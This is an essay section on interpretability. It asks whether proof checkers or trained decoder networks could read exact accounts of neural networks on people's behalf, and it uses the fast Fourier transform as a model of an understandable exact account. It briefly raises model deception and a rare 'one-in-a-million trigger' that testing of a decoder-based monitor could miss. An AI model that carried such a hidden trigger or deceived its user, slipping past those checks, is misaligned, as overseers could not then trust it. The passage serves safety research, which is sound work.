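### Readers other than people

Perhaps the reader of an exact account doesn't need to be a person. This idea has two versions, which have different problems.

A machine can check a proof about the network, so that people only have to read the statement it proves. This already works well in mathematics. Anthropic says that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People can trust such a proof without reading it if they trust the checker, which can be a fairly small program, and make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem.

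We might want to prove that no text of up to 50 tokens can raise a certain logit in a network above 5. A person could understand this statement without understanding the proof. But many properties we care about are hard to state this precisely. Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, "The model never deceives its user" has no agreed formal version.

In the second version, a machine analyzes the network and reports the results to people. Greenblatt finds something like this promising and suggests training a decoder, a second network that learns to interpret the first one's internal activity. He thinks this may suit how models work better than a very mechanistic approach does.

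However, the decoder's report would be another simplified account, which could leave out rare behaviour just as a human summary could. We would also have to trust the decoder. We can test its predictions of what the network will do on new inputs, but those tests will also miss the one-in-a-million trigger.

Neither version needs the full expansion, which for a large model is too long for even a machine to read. A machine, like a person, would have to work from the factored form or some other compressed description.

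One speaker in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* is more optimistic about what people could eventually understand. He compares our present understanding of language models to the time before anyone knew the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into frequencies. He expects people to find algorithms for processing language inside these models that nobody knew about. He thinks researchers should study a network's mathematics without assuming that the network contains human concepts.

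The fast Fourier transform is a good example of an exact account that is also understandable. For a signal of 1,024 numbers, the direct method takes about a million multiplications, while the fast one reuses partial results to get the same answer with about 5,000. The fast method is therefore a factored form of a long sum. Students learn it in a lecture or two, which they could not do with a list of a million products.

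The speaker also proposes testing whether we have understood such an algorithm by seeing if we can write the language program ourselves in Python, without training a network. He asks only that the program do "a decent job", not that it match the model exactly.
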